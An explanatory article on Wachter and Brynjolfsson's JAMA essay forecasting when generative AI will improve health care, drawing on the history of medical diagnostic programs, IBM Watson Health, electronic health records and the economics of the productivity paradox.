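# Wachter and Brynjolfsson's JAMA essay "Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?"

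## What is the essay, and which earlier technologies does it look back on?

*Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?* is an essay by the physician Robert Wachter and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson about how soon generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) will improve American medicine. JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published it online on 30 November 2023, a year to the day after the public launch of ChatGPT, a generative AI chatbot, and in print on 2 January 2024 (volume 331, issue 1, pages 65–69).

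Wachter and Brynjolfsson argue that general purpose technologies, which change work across many industries, often take years to produce benefits, and that they are harder to introduce in health care than in most fields. They still expect generative AI to bring meaningful improvements sooner than earlier technologies did, because the tools improve quickly and health care organisations are readier than they used to be to change how they work. They expect this to take 5 to 10 years, when it might once have taken decades.

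JAMA published the essay as a Special Communication. It is a forecast backed by argument rather than new data, and its abstract has sections for "Importance", "Observations", and "Conclusions and Relevance" but none for methods or results. The strength of its case therefore depends on how well the history of earlier technologies applies to generative AI in health care, and on what has happened since publication.

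Electricity and the computer are the usual examples of a general purpose technology. Economists look for such a technology to raise productivity, meaning output per unit of input, such as patient visits per hour of staff time. Wachter and Brynjolfsson set a looser test of "productivity and/or quality gains", which a hospital could meet by becoming safer at the same cost.

Wachter and Brynjolfsson hope AI will ease several large problems in health care. In a passage that Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes on his technology and innovation blog, they cite an estimate that 30% of the $4.3 trillion the US spends on health care each year, or about $1.3 trillion, adds little or no value. They add that preventable mistakes kill many tens of thousands of people a year, and that access to care is fragmented and unequal. Only the waste is directly a productivity problem, and software that speeds up billing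 could leave preventable deaths and unequal access unchanged.

### The authors

Wachter chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). UCSF's profile *Robert Wachter, MD* credits him with coining the word "hospitalist" in 1996, for a doctor who specialises in caring for people in hospital. He also wrote *The Digital Doctor* (2015), a book about how computers changed medicine, with "Hope, Hype and Harm" in its subtitle. He still held the UCSF post in October 2026, when the Institute for Healthcare Improvement interviewed him for *AI in Healthcare*. By then he had also published *A Giant Leap*, a book on medical AI. Victoria Colliver's interview with him about the essay for UCSF, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care*, wrongly calls him chair of the whole School of Medicine.

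Six months before the JAMA essay, Wachter (2023), in *Will GPT-4 be the technology that finally transforms healthcare for the better?*, described giving hard clinical cases to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. He rated its reasoning close to that of a very good medical resident, a doctor still in training. He was confident that such software would automate much of billing, documentation and scheduling, but would not say whether the benefits would take two years or twenty. The JAMA forecast is much narrower. Wachter also advises several digital health companies, according to his biographical note there, which is relevant when weighing his optimistic forecast.

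Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose profile of him, *Erik Brynjolfsson*, lists him among the first researchers to measure information technology's contribution to productivity. He also studied the part played by "organizational capital", which is roughly the routines, skills and management habits that a firm builds up around its machines. Wachter told Colliver that Brynjolfsson coined the phrase "the productivity paradox of information technology" in 1993 to describe the long wait between adopting a technology and seeing the gains.

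### Diagnostic programs, 1960s to 1980s

In the abstract, Wachter and Brynjolfsson refer only briefly to "prior efforts to implement AI and electronic health records". Wachter told Colliver that the medical AI systems of the 1960s through the 1980s "all failed miserably". He said this was partly because the systems were not very good, but mostly because their developers started with the hardest problem, replacing the doctor's brain in diagnosis.

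People who worked on those programs wrote about what went wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 review for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits found that few programs, if any, were actively advising physicians. Researchers in the 1960s had tried flow charts, Boolean algebra, pattern matching and decision analysis, but none had much practical value outside very narrow domains. In the early 1970s, researchers began studying how experienced clinicians solve problems and writing programs to imitate them.

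Some of these programs used rules. MYCIN, which a Stanford team built to choose antibiotics for severe infections, linked rules of the form "If this is so, then do that". A first rule might have the program find the best therapy if the patient had an organism that needed treating. The program then looked for other rules to establish whether there was such an organism, and accepted a conclusion once a numerical score passed a threshold. Because rules interact, their writers had to foresee how each would behave alongside all the others, and new knowledge often interfered with the old in ways that were hard to repair. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the same technique did well at finding faults in telephone lines and configuring computer systems. Those domains are small, and a missed fault in a telephone network does less harm than a misdiagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

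Other programs compared the patient with stored profiles of diseases. The best known, INTERNIST-1, began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010), by Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student, explains how the profiles worked. Each listed about 85 findings on average, with two numbers for each finding. "Evoking strength", from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding pointed to the disease, and "frequency", from 1 to 5, measured how often the disease produced the finding. Fever in alcoholic hepatitis scored 0 for evoking strength and 4 for frequency, because fever is far too common to suggest the disease, but most patients with the disease have one. Another number recorded how important it was to explain a finding. Writing one profile usually took two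 to four weeks of full-time work and required reading 50 to 250 journal articles, and the whole collection took about 50 person-years.

In 1982 Miller and his colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It performed impressively, though it had no proper way to represent an illness's severity or its course over time. It was also nearly unusable, because a single case took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time and only people with an account at one Stanford computing facility could run the program directly. Miller also came to think that the project had misjudged what doctors needed, because few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard.

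Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, attributed part of the early systems' poor reception to their overly ambitious design. An "oracle" was meant to take in a complete case and return the answer. Miller and Masarie's replacement, Quick Medical Reference, ran on a personal computer and handled smaller questions in seconds or minutes, such as which diseases have findings that closely resemble those of acute gout. Miller's settled view was that computer diagnosis should assist clinicians and never replace them.

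All this supports Wachter's main point, and it comes from the people with most reason to resist it. "Failed miserably" is still a little harsh, because a few programs found narrow uses, such as evaluating lung-function tests, and the INTERNIST-1 disease profiles were reused in its successor. Schwartz and colleagues also blame the technology more than Wachter does. They argue that most programs lacked any knowledge of how diseases work inside the body, and that the newer ones that had it could be impractically slow.

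In 1970, Schwartz predicted that by 2000 computers would act as a powerful extension of the physician's intellect. In 1987, he and his co-authors thought it still possible that a range of very helpful programs would exist by 2000, but unlikely much sooner. Even in 2021, doctors did not routinely use diagnostic support programs, according to *Assessing the Performance of a New Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Support Tool*, a test of one such program.

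### Watson Health

IBM put far more money into its attempt. Its Watson computer won the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company founded Watson Health in 2015 (Cordon and Kaboli, 2022). IBM spent more than $4 billion on acquisitions to build the division, the business news site Verdict reported. The product furthest along in clinical use was Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments.

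In 2017 reporters from STAT, a health news outlet, examined how hospitals around the world were using IBM's Watson, and Scientific American published their findings as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Watson's recommendations came from a couple of dozen physicians at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, who told the system how to treat patients with given characteristics, although IBM had promoted it as a machine that drew new insights from masses of data. Watson also searched the medical literature and attached relevant papers, but these did not determine its advice. It was trained on the Sloan Kettering doctors' treatment preferences, not on data about which patients lived longer. Updating it was slow manual work. The hospital's lead trainer recalled that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed worldwide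 within a week, but people still had to add the new literature and cases to Watson.

There was little evidence that Watson helped anyone. STAT found no independent study of the product, and IBM had run no clinical trial. Most of the public research measured how often Watson agreed with oncologists. In an unpublished Danish study they agreed about 33% of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy the product. Agreement elsewhere reached 96% for some cancers, but even that shows only that the software could reproduce existing practice. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson, but just two in the United States had adopted it. IBM replied that the product was young, improving fast and already saving doctors time, and many doctors in India and Southeast Asia agreed that it saved time.

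A separate project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston went worse. STAT put its cost at $60 million over more than three years. CIO, a magazine for technology managers, drew on a University of Texas audit and gave $62 million over more than four, with almost $40 million going to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without board approval. Mismanagement explains some of the failure, but Lynda Chin, who had led the project, told STAT that the first big obstacle was the medical record, with its acronyms, shorthand and human errors. Teaching a machine to read such records, she said, was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Wachter told Colliver that he expected generative AI to summarise complicated patient records, among other jobs.

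Like INTERNIST-1, Watson for Oncology was meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment in difficult cases, but it had a much larger marketing budget. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners for an undisclosed price (Francisco Partners, 2022).

### Electronic health records

The third technology, the electronic health record (EHR), did spread. It is the digital version of a patient's chart, which clinicians use for notes, orders, results and billing. American hospitals were slow to buy EHRs. Wachter told Colliver this was partly because the hospital or doctor paid for the computer while some of the savings went to the insurance company. He also cited the complexity of health care, privacy rules and people's resistance to change.

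Federal money increased the use of EHRs. The HITECH Act, which became law in 2009 during the Great Recession and which the government began to implement in 2010, paid providers to adopt them. Wachter and Brynjolfsson write, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, that fewer than 1 in 10 US hospitals had an EHR when the act passed. A decade later, more than 9 in 10 had one.

Wachter and Brynjolfsson credit EHRs with reducing medication errors and "numerous other benefits", but they call the evidence on productivity mixed, particularly after counting the extra time clinicians spend on documentation. Clinicians often name the EHR as a major reason for their dissatisfaction and burnout. Wachter had written in his GPT-4 essay that physicians felt the documentation the software required was turning them into data-entry clerks.

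The newest burden on physicians came from EHR portals, which let patients see their doctor's notes, lab results and x-rays and send the doctor messages. Patients had reason to welcome the portals, but they sent so many messages that physicians answered them after hours and without pay. Counting visits per hour would miss both the patients' quick answers and the physicians' evening work.

Nearly every hospital had an EHR within about ten years, and the systems did much of what they were supposed to do, but the gain in productivity was still in doubt. Bad technology or poor sales therefore can't easily explain the slow progress. Still, Wachter told Colliver that generative AI would not need the new hardware or wholesale reorganisation that EHRs had required, because that decade had left charts in digital form and doctors and nurses already doing much of their work at a computer.

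## Why do new technologies take so long to raise productivity?

Other organisations bought computers and waited for the gains before hospitals did. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American businesses were buying computers fast, yet US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by only 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, according to Wladawsky-Berger. From the mid-1990s it grew by more than 2.5% a year. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at the lower rate and in about 28 at the higher one.

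Heavy spending on a new technology can bring little measured productivity gain for years, a pattern economists call the productivity paradox. Wachter and Brynjolfsson base their forecast on one explanation of the paradox, but economists have proposed several others.

### Brynjolfsson's review of 1993

In *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993), Brynjolfsson reviewed earlier research, much of which was discouraging. Loveman had studied 60 business units and found that computers added roughly nothing to their output over five years. Morrison and Berndt, who covered all of US manufacturing, estimated that an extra dollar of computer spending produced about 80 cents of value. Cron and Sobol had found that medical supply wholesalers that used computers heavily tended to perform either very well or very badly. Brynjolfsson took this to mean that something besides the computers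 explained the difference in their performance.

He sorted the possible explanations into four groups:

- Mismeasurement: the benefits exist but the statistics miss them. Bank customers gain from a cash machine that works all night, for example, but official figures may count only the number of transactions.
- Delay: people and firms need time to learn how to use the technology.
- Redistribution: computers help one firm at another's expense, so the economy as a whole gains nothing.
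- Mismanagement: firms buy computers they shouldn't, or lay them over old ways of working.

If the problem is mismeasurement or delay, the gains are already there or on their way. Under redistribution or mismanagement they may never come.

In 1993 Brynjolfsson suspected that mismeasurement explained most of the shortfall. He also pointed out that computers were too small a part of the economy to show up clearly. The country's stock of computer equipment was worth about 10% of a year's national output. A 20% return on that stock would raise output by 2%, but spread over the some 30 years it had taken to build up, this came to less than 0.1% a year. Triplett (1999) put a similar point first on his list of explanations in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. Thirty years later, Wachter and Brynjolfsson gave most weight to the way organisations work.

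### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The best-known explanation for the delay comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared the computer with the electric motor in 1990. The economics writer Tim Harford retells the story in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. By 1883 electric motors were driving factory machinery, but in 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

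A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts and gears carried power from the shaft to every machine. Owners who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else were often disappointed by the savings. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. This would have been impractical with steam because small steam engines were very inefficient. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of production instead of around the shaft, and run each one only when they needed it. Buildings could be lighter and more spread out. Workers had more control over their pace, so owners also had to change how they hired, trained and paid them.

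*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that for about three decades, US manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Redesigned factories were one reason for the faster growth. Harford adds that mains electricity had become cheaper and more reliable, and that limits on immigration had pushed up wages, which gave owners a reason to get more out of each worker.

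James Watt's steam engine helped start the Industrial Revolution in the 1780s, but Wladawsky-Berger notes that it had no perceptible effect on the British economy until the 1830s.

### Flawed tools and unchanged workplaces

Wachter and Brynjolfsson name two causes of delay, which Dr. Jayne (2023) summarises in *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 12/4/23*, a physician's column on the health technology site HIStalk. One is that early versions of a technology are flawed and need several rounds of improvement. INTERNIST-1, for example, was far too slow for everyday use.

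Wachter and Brynjolfsson think the other cause, "the processes, structure, and culture of the workplace", is more important. An organisation has to make complementary innovations, which are the changes in workflow, skills, leadership or culture that a technology needs before it can raise productivity. Economists call two investments complementary when each raises the return on the other. Small motors, for example, were worth more in a factory laid out for them, and the new layout was worth little without the motors.

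The evidence for computers came from comparing companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1998) state their thesis in the subtitle of *Beyond the Productivity Paradox*: "Computers are the Catalyst for Bigger Changes". By Harford's account of their research, many companies gained little or nothing from buying computers, while others did very well because they were willing to reorganise, which often meant decentralising, outsourcing, simplifying supply chains and offering customers more choice. In a later paper, *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt add that the link between computers and productivity appeared well before the national figures picked up. Part of the delay Solow noticed was therefore the time it took for the gains to show up in national statistics.

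This is better evidence than the history of electricity, because it compares firms that had the same technology at the same time. The cause is still uncertain, because a well-run company may be good at both choosing computers and reorganising, and might have prospered anyway.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, gives a longer list of what a general purpose technology needs: new buildings and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulation and kinds of legal property, and even "new habits of mind". He writes that getting all this in place typically takes decades, and that some of the money spent in the meantime goes into experiments that fail.

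### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising takes time and money before it produces any return. Measured productivity can therefore dip while organisations invest in complementary changes, and rise afterwards. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because its graph looks roughly like a letter J.

In a hypothetical clinic, ten doctors each see 20 patients a day, or 200 in all. The clinic buys new software and takes one doctor off patient care to redesign its work around the software. The other nine see 180 patients, but the clinic still pays ten doctors, so visits per paid doctor fall by 10%. After the redesign, the tenth doctor goes back to seeing patients, and every doctor can see 22 a day. The clinic then has 220 visits a day, 10% more than at the start, on the same payroll.

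| Stage | Doctors paid | Doctors seeing patients | Visits a day | Visits per paid doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| During the redesign | 10 | 9 | 180 | 18 |
| After the redesign | 10 | 10 | 220 | 22 |
| Software without any redesign | 10 | 10 | 200 | 20 |

The clinic loses 20 visits a day during the redesign and gains 20 a day afterwards. If the redesign takes six months, the clinic needs another six to make up the lost visits. In month five, the project would look like a failure because the clinic would have seen only losses.

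If the redesign never comes, the ten doctors still see 200 patients a day, but the clinic also pays for the software. It gets the same output from more input, so its productivity stays slightly lower than before. A clinic that starts the redesign and gives up does worse, because it also loses 20 visits a day for months before returning to 200. During those months, its figures are identical to those of the clinic that succeeds.

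Part of the dip comes from how people measure productivity. The tenth doctor is producing a better way to run the clinic, but that work doesn't add to the number of visits. Brynjolfsson described a similar problem in 1993. Companies book software and training as a cost in the year they pay for them, although the benefits last for several years. If spending keeps growing, the cost of each new round hides the benefits of the one before.

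Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson apply this reasoning to recent technologies. They argue that optimism about the future is consistent with disappointing statistics about the past, and that economists should expect both while a technology restructures the economy.

### Have hospitals followed the pattern?

Wachter had applied the argument to computers in medicine well before the JAMA essay. In *The Productivity Paradox*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, Wachter (2015) describes the experience of David Blumenthal, a former federal coordinator for health IT. Blumenthal had created the "meaningful use" requirements, which hospitals had to meet to receive federal EHR money. He then had to meet them himself when he managed a Boston hospital group's move to a new EHR from 2011 to 2013, and he found that the great challenge was the need for redesign.

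Jones, Heaton and colleagues (2012) drew lessons for health care from other industries in *Unraveling the IT Productivity Paradox*, a commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They worried that productivity was being mismeasured. RAND's press release on the commentary, *Productivity Gains from Health IT Must Await Bigger Changes to Health System* (2012), cites a finding that under 2% of the performance measures for outpatient care were suitable for detecting the effects of computerisation. A doctor who deals with some problems by telephone or email looks less productive on existing measures, even if patients get more convenient and effective care.

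Jones and colleagues also thought health care was managing the change badly if it merely put its paper routines on a screen, because other industries had seen gains only after redesigning their work. This is mostly an argument by analogy, but two groups of economists have tested it on data from American hospitals.

McCullough, Parente and Town (2013), in *Health Information Technology and Patient Outcomes*, studied more than 6.6 million Medicare admissions from 2002 to 2007 for pneumonia, heart failure, narrowed heart arteries or a heart attack. They compared the change in death rates at hospitals that gained both an EHR and electronic ordering with the change over the same years at hospitals without them. They used heart attacks as a check because staff treat them quickly and follow a set routine, so these systems should make little difference. A fall in heart attack deaths would suggest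 that the hospital had improved in some other way.

For the average patient, the effect was very close to zero. McCullough and colleagues then tested whether a lack of complements explained this result. The systems worked no better at hospitals that had fully implemented more of 11 meaningful-use functions, such as warnings about drug interactions, or at hospitals where doctors wrote more of their medication orders electronically. Hospitals that adopted later also did no better, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals improved with experience.

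The sickest patients did benefit. Across the conditions that the researchers expected computers to affect, deaths fell by about 200 per 100,000 admissions, and by about 500 for pneumonia. The gains went mainly to patients who needed several kinds of specialist or a lot of monitoring. Care seemed to get very slightly worse for the least sick patients, though the change was usually too small to rule out chance. McCullough and colleagues suggest that badly designed screens may have been responsible, so poor usability could also help explain the weak average result.

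These results count against the theory, but the test was narrow. The 11 functions are largely software features, and the researchers had no measure of whether a hospital had retrained its staff or changed who did what. The absence of learning is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a J-curve requires results to improve with time. Still, only about 1% of hospitals had electronic ordering in 2002, so few had long to learn.

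*The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues, 2014) examined operating costs at thousands of hospitals between 1996 and 2009. Costs rose slightly, on average, when a hospital adopted an EHR, but after three years they had fallen at hospitals in areas where businesses used a lot of IT. The working-paper version, summarised in Nesvisky's *Does Health Information Technology Reduce Costs?* (2013), reported a fall of 3.4%. Hospitals in other areas still had higher costs after six years. Hospitals whose own IT staff had worked on older generations of software also saved money.

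This pattern looks much more like a J-curve, with skilled people as the complement to IT. Hospitals outside IT-intensive areas resemble the invented clinic that never redesigned its work. But Dranove and colleagues found associations, which may reflect other differences between the two groups of hospitals. Both studies' data also end by 2009, the year the HITECH Act passed, so they cover hospitals that bought EHRs before the federal subsidies. Hospitals that adopted EHRs later may have been less prepared.

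### Why the delay may be longer in health care

Wachter and Brynjolfsson list several features of health care that make new technology harder to introduce, and Dr. Jayne and Wladawsky-Berger both summarise them. Some make the tools harder to improve. Errors can harm patients, so developers can't release a rough version and fix it as they go. A handful of companies supply EHRs to the vast majority of providers, so a small firm with a good idea may struggle to reach those providers.

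The data are messy too, because some come from billing and compliance and some from clinical notes. Medical knowledge also keeps changing, and by one estimate scientific journals publish nearly two million articles a year, so a tool that learned from old patient records may give outdated or even dangerous advice.

Health care is also hard to reorganise because it is highly regulated, privacy rules restrict the sharing of data that AI needs, and people disagree about who owns the data. Clinicians, hospitals, insurers, employers, drug companies, device makers and government all have their own interests. Wachter and Brynjolfsson therefore expect a technology to spread more easily if it helps several of these groups at once. EHRs, whose savings went partly to insurers, often did not do this.

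The list makes a long delay plausible. It also means that whenever a technology disappoints, someone can find an obstacle to blame.

### Could anything show that the theory is wrong?

A commenter on Dr. Jayne's column who had spent a career in computing denied that there was any paradox. The commenter argued that changing people's minds is the slowest part of any system, and that computers that don't meet people's needs are changed until they do. The change may be abrupt or gradual, but "it always happens." In this view, the paradox is only a delay that will shrink until nobody talks about it.

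David agrees about the word "paradox", writing that slow gains are paradoxical only to people who expect technology to advance smoothly and raise productivity at once. But he calls the gains "neither assured" nor safe from being outweighed by the cost of failed approaches, and he says that no automatic market mechanism guarantees a recovery in productivity. He also quotes two more pessimistic economists, Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt, who thought in 1997 that the growing pains of information technology might change in nature without going away.

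The disagreement matters because no evidence could refute a theory that the gains always arrive eventually. If hospitals saw no gains after ten years, its defenders could say that the complementary innovations were still missing, and they could take any gains that did appear as proof that the innovations were in place. This reasoning is circular whenever success is the only evidence that an organisation has made the right changes.

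The historical examples don't show how to tell a slow start from a failure, because steam, electricity and computers are famous for having succeeded. IBM defended Watson for Oncology as young and improving fast, which is what a believer in the J-curve would have said, but it sold Watson Health less than five years later.

Redistribution also remains a possible alternative explanation in health care. Hospitals could use AI to win more payments from insurers, while insurers use it to refuse more claims. Each side might have good reason to keep spending on AI, but patients would never benefit from that spending.

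Researchers can avoid the circularity by saying in advance which changes a technology needs, then comparing organisations that have made them with organisations that haven't. McCullough and colleagues did this with the functions they could measure and found no difference. If later studies measured retraining and redesigned work directly and still found no difference, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

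Wachter and Brynjolfsson's forecast can also be proved wrong, because they gave a time frame. They predicted 5 to 10 years, which means between late 2028 and late 2033. If generative AI hasn't meaningfully improved health care by late 2033, their forecast will have failed, even if someone can still name a complementary innovation that hospitals haven't made.

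## Why did the authors expect generative AI to be quicker, and what did readers say?

Wachter and Brynjolfsson based their forecast on two questions, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes. The first was whether generative AI would go through rounds of improvement faster than earlier technologies did. The second was whether health care would develop the complementary skills and processes sooner, or need fewer of them. These questions match the two causes of delay, flawed early tools and unchanged workplaces. They were optimistic about both questions.

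### Compared with electronic health records

Wachter and Brynjolfsson base their case for faster improvement mostly on the technology itself. Studna (2023), in *The Promise and Challenges of Generative AI in Healthcare*, reports their view that generative AI can get better over time with limited human supervision. INTERNIST-1 and Watson for Oncology, by contrast, had depended on people to add new knowledge by hand. Wachter told Colliver that generative AI had improved significantly in the past year alone.

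Fast change makes AI harder to regulate, though. Wachter pointed out that regulating AI that advises a whole system of care, and might give different answers the day after its approval, is different from regulating a new drug or an algorithm that reads pathology slides. A hospital that tests such a system before using it has the same problem, and repeating the test after every update takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

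Application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange data, had made it easier for outside companies to link their tools to the major vendors' electronic health records (EHRs), so a small company could reach doctors without building an EHR of its own. Wachter and Brynjolfsson add, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, that the major vendors were rapidly building generative AI into their own products to stay ahead of these competitors. Such competition should speed up improvement, and a tool inside the EHR also spares clinicians from copying text between programs. But Wachter conceded to Colliver that integration was still harder than it needed to be.

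Generative AI also required less preparation than EHRs. Hospitals could deliver it over the computers and internet connections they already had. Users needed no special training, which Wachter and Brynjolfsson thought partly explained why ChatGPT gained 100 million users in its first two months.

That figure is good evidence that people can start using a chatbot without help, but weak evidence that clinicians can use one safely at work. Dr. Jayne described doctors' contagious enthusiasm for having ChatGPT write their insurance letters, but found that people using such tools rarely understood the risks of entering patients' protected information. She also warned that doctors could be liable if they let staff use AI to manage patients without reviewing all of its output.

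Ease of use also doesn't remove the need to redesign work. Wachter told Colliver that generative AI didn't require "wholesale changes in the way work is done", but said in the same interview that the system "has to change the way work is done" to take advantage of it. The two statements are compatible if the first is about starting to use the software and the second is about benefiting from it. For example, a doctor who saves ten minutes on notes can see another patient only if the clinic changes its schedule.

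*Leveraging AI to reduce operational healthcare costs* (Wong, Nallamothu and colleagues, 2026), which cites the essay on this point, gives a larger example. In nearly every health system, individual physicians decide how often their patients come back, with little evidence to guide them. AI could estimate each patient's need for follow-up and free up appointments for others. By one estimate, cutting follow-up by one visit a year could save $1.9 billion nationally. Doctors could learn to read the software's estimates in minutes, but persuading them to change their schedules in response would probably take much longer.

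Hospitals had to reorganise when they adopted electronic health records, whether or not they did it well. Generative AI can fit into existing routines, so its ease of use could speed up adoption but also make it easier for hospitals to put off reorganising.

### Were health care organisations ready?

In the abstract, Wachter and Brynjolfsson write that many health care organisations "are poised to implement" the changes in culture, leadership, workforce and workflow that digital tools often need. They expected this partly because hospitals already had digital patient data and staff who were used to working with such data. According to Dr. Jayne's summary, hospitals could also call on clinical informaticists, who specialise in using information technology in patient care, and on people experienced in designing software around its users.

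Wachter also told Colliver that he and his fellow leaders had learned from earlier failures and were "less naïve than we used to be" about what it takes to introduce digital tools. He said good organisations had trained leaders and created governance structures to make this easier. His example was his own employer, UCSF Health, which is unlikely to be typical.

Health systems and clinicians also had motives to adopt generative AI. Health systems were under growing pressure to provide better, safer and fairer care at lower cost, and they were short of nearly every kind of staff. Wachter expected these shortages and high levels of burnout to soften in health care the kind of labour disputes over AI that had recently appeared in the entertainment and car industries. For clinicians, generative AI might ease the burden of documentation and inbox messages that earlier digital tools had created.

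Digital data and trained informaticists reduce the preparation still needed. The effect of staff shortages and cost pressure is less clear, because they give a hospital a reason to change but fewer people and less money to do it with. A clinic already short of doctors would struggle to take one off patient care to redesign its work.

Experience with EHRs could also have made clinicians more resistant to AI. In *AI in the Health Care Sector*, a Brookings Institution case study, Baily and Kane (2025) quote the Stanford physician Nirav Shah, who said that admitting a patient used to take him 45 minutes on paper and now took an hour and 45 minutes with an EHR. This is one doctor's recollection, but Baily and Kane see such disappointment as a source of resistance.

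Wachter and Brynjolfsson's word "many" is hard to test, and later evidence on readiness is mixed. Wong and colleagues cite a finding that only 61% of US hospitals had evaluated AI models locally before deploying them. They add that hospital IT departments, built to support tools such as EHRs, often lack expertise in AI. Running an EHR therefore only partly prepares a hospital for AI.

### The predictions

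Wachter and Brynjolfsson expected generative AI's early successes to come from "areas of waste and administrative friction", in a passage Wladawsky-Berger quotes. Their examples were writing a doctor's note, scheduling an appointment, and sending an insurer a bill or a prior authorization request, which asks the insurer to approve care in advance. They expected diagnosis and treatment recommendations to come later, and thought experience with administrative work would likely help prepare for them.

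Wachter gave Colliver a longer list of early uses, including medication refills, letters to patients and other doctors, answers to some patient questions, and summaries of complicated records. He also expected some early use in diagnosis, but mainly to suggest possibilities to a physician. This order follows from his view of why the early diagnostic programs failed.

However, administrative and clinical work are hard to separate. A clerical mistake, such as leaving a drug allergy out of a summary, can injure a patient.

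The predictions can be set out with the results that would count against them:

| Prediction | Time given | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative uses succeed before diagnosis and treatment | "Early"; no date | Diagnostic or treatment tools bring clear benefits first |
| Scribes and some back-office automation make a big difference | "Relatively quickly" | Years of wide use with little change in time, cost or quality |
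| Generative AI does not completely transform health care | "The next few years" | A complete transformation within a few years of 2023 |
| Health care overcomes the productivity paradox | 5 to 10 years | No meaningful gains by late 2033 |
| Some digitally advanced organisations overcome it sooner | Less than 5 years, on the most natural reading | No such gains at leading organisations by late 2028 |

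Some of the essay's wording is more tentative than the table. Wachter and Brynjolfsson wrote that scribes "could" make a big difference and that health care "may" get past the paradox in 5 to 10 years. They also wrote, in a sentence Studna quotes, that generative AI may deliver on its promise "within a few years, not decades" if its advantages help with the obstacles. That sounds faster, but the 5-to-10-year range is more precise and makes a fairer test.

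Wachter and Brynjolfsson also give no figure for the gains they predict. Wachter told Colliver that industries which overcame the paradox in the past saw "massive gains in productivity", but in the abstract he and Brynjolfsson predict only "meaningful improvements". The Harvard economist David Cutler and three McKinsey consultants estimated, according to Baily and Kane, that AI could raise health care productivity by 5–10% within five years. Wong and colleagues put the savings at $200 billion to $360 billion a year. Saving $360 billion would be meaningful, but it is only a little over a quarter of the $1.3 trillion that Wachter and Brynjolfsson thought the US was spending each year with little or no benefit.

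### The conditions

"None of this will happen automatically," Wachter and Brynjolfsson wrote, in a passage that Studna quotes. They wanted developers to deal with bias, safety, affordability and hallucinations (false statements that the software presents as fact). Regulators would need standards that made generative AI trustworthy without unduly stifling innovation.

Wachter and Brynjolfsson gave the most important job to health care leaders. Leaders would have to choose the uses that would most benefit their organisations, pay close attention to the complementary innovations still needed, and limit both the known problems with generative AI and any unforeseen ones.

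Wachter mentioned two more difficulties to Colliver. AI would be expensive, so health systems would invest only if they expected a return. Doctors and nurses would also have to trust the software when it deserved trust, without "falling asleep at the metaphorical wheel". Baily and Kane cite a radiology study in which some doctors deferred to AI too much and others dismissed it too much.

In *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, a position statement from the Society of General Internal Medicine, Crowe, Shah and colleagues (2024) say developers should bear more of this burden. They object to a growing expectation that physicians will simply supervise generative AI and catch its mistakes. They argue that physicians shouldn't have to question AI when they plan a patient's care, just as pilots shouldn't have to question their GPS when they make a flight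 plan. Generative AI didn't come close to meeting that standard when they wrote, and they called its errors and omissions its major technical weakness. Until it does, someone has to check its work, and the time that takes reduces any gain in productivity.

### How readers responded

The first responses were few and mostly friendly. Wladawsky-Berger, who had recently written about the complexity of health care, summarised the essay sympathetically. Studna's article in *Pharmaceutical Executive* and Applied Clinical Trials' *Will Generative AI Live Up to its High Expectations in Healthcare?* (2023) appeared on the same day with nearly identical text. Both relayed the argument without assessing it and misidentified the journal as *JAMA Network Open*. Studna opened by telling the drug industry to draw up the "actionable roadmaps" that Wachter and Brynjolfsson had asked of health care leaders.

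Tejas Sathe and his colleagues agreed with the essay and wrote a letter to add some points. JAMA did not accept the letter, and they released it as a preprint.

The columnist Dr. Jayne was excited to read the essay but doubted that organisations were ready. Dr. Jayne often worked with organisations still struggling to adopt "innovations" more than a decade old. Many of these innovations were simple, fairly cheap changes to people's roles and routines, but they needed agreement among everyone involved, which was sometimes hard to get. Dr. Jayne wondered whether labelling them "AI-driven" would persuade people to try them.

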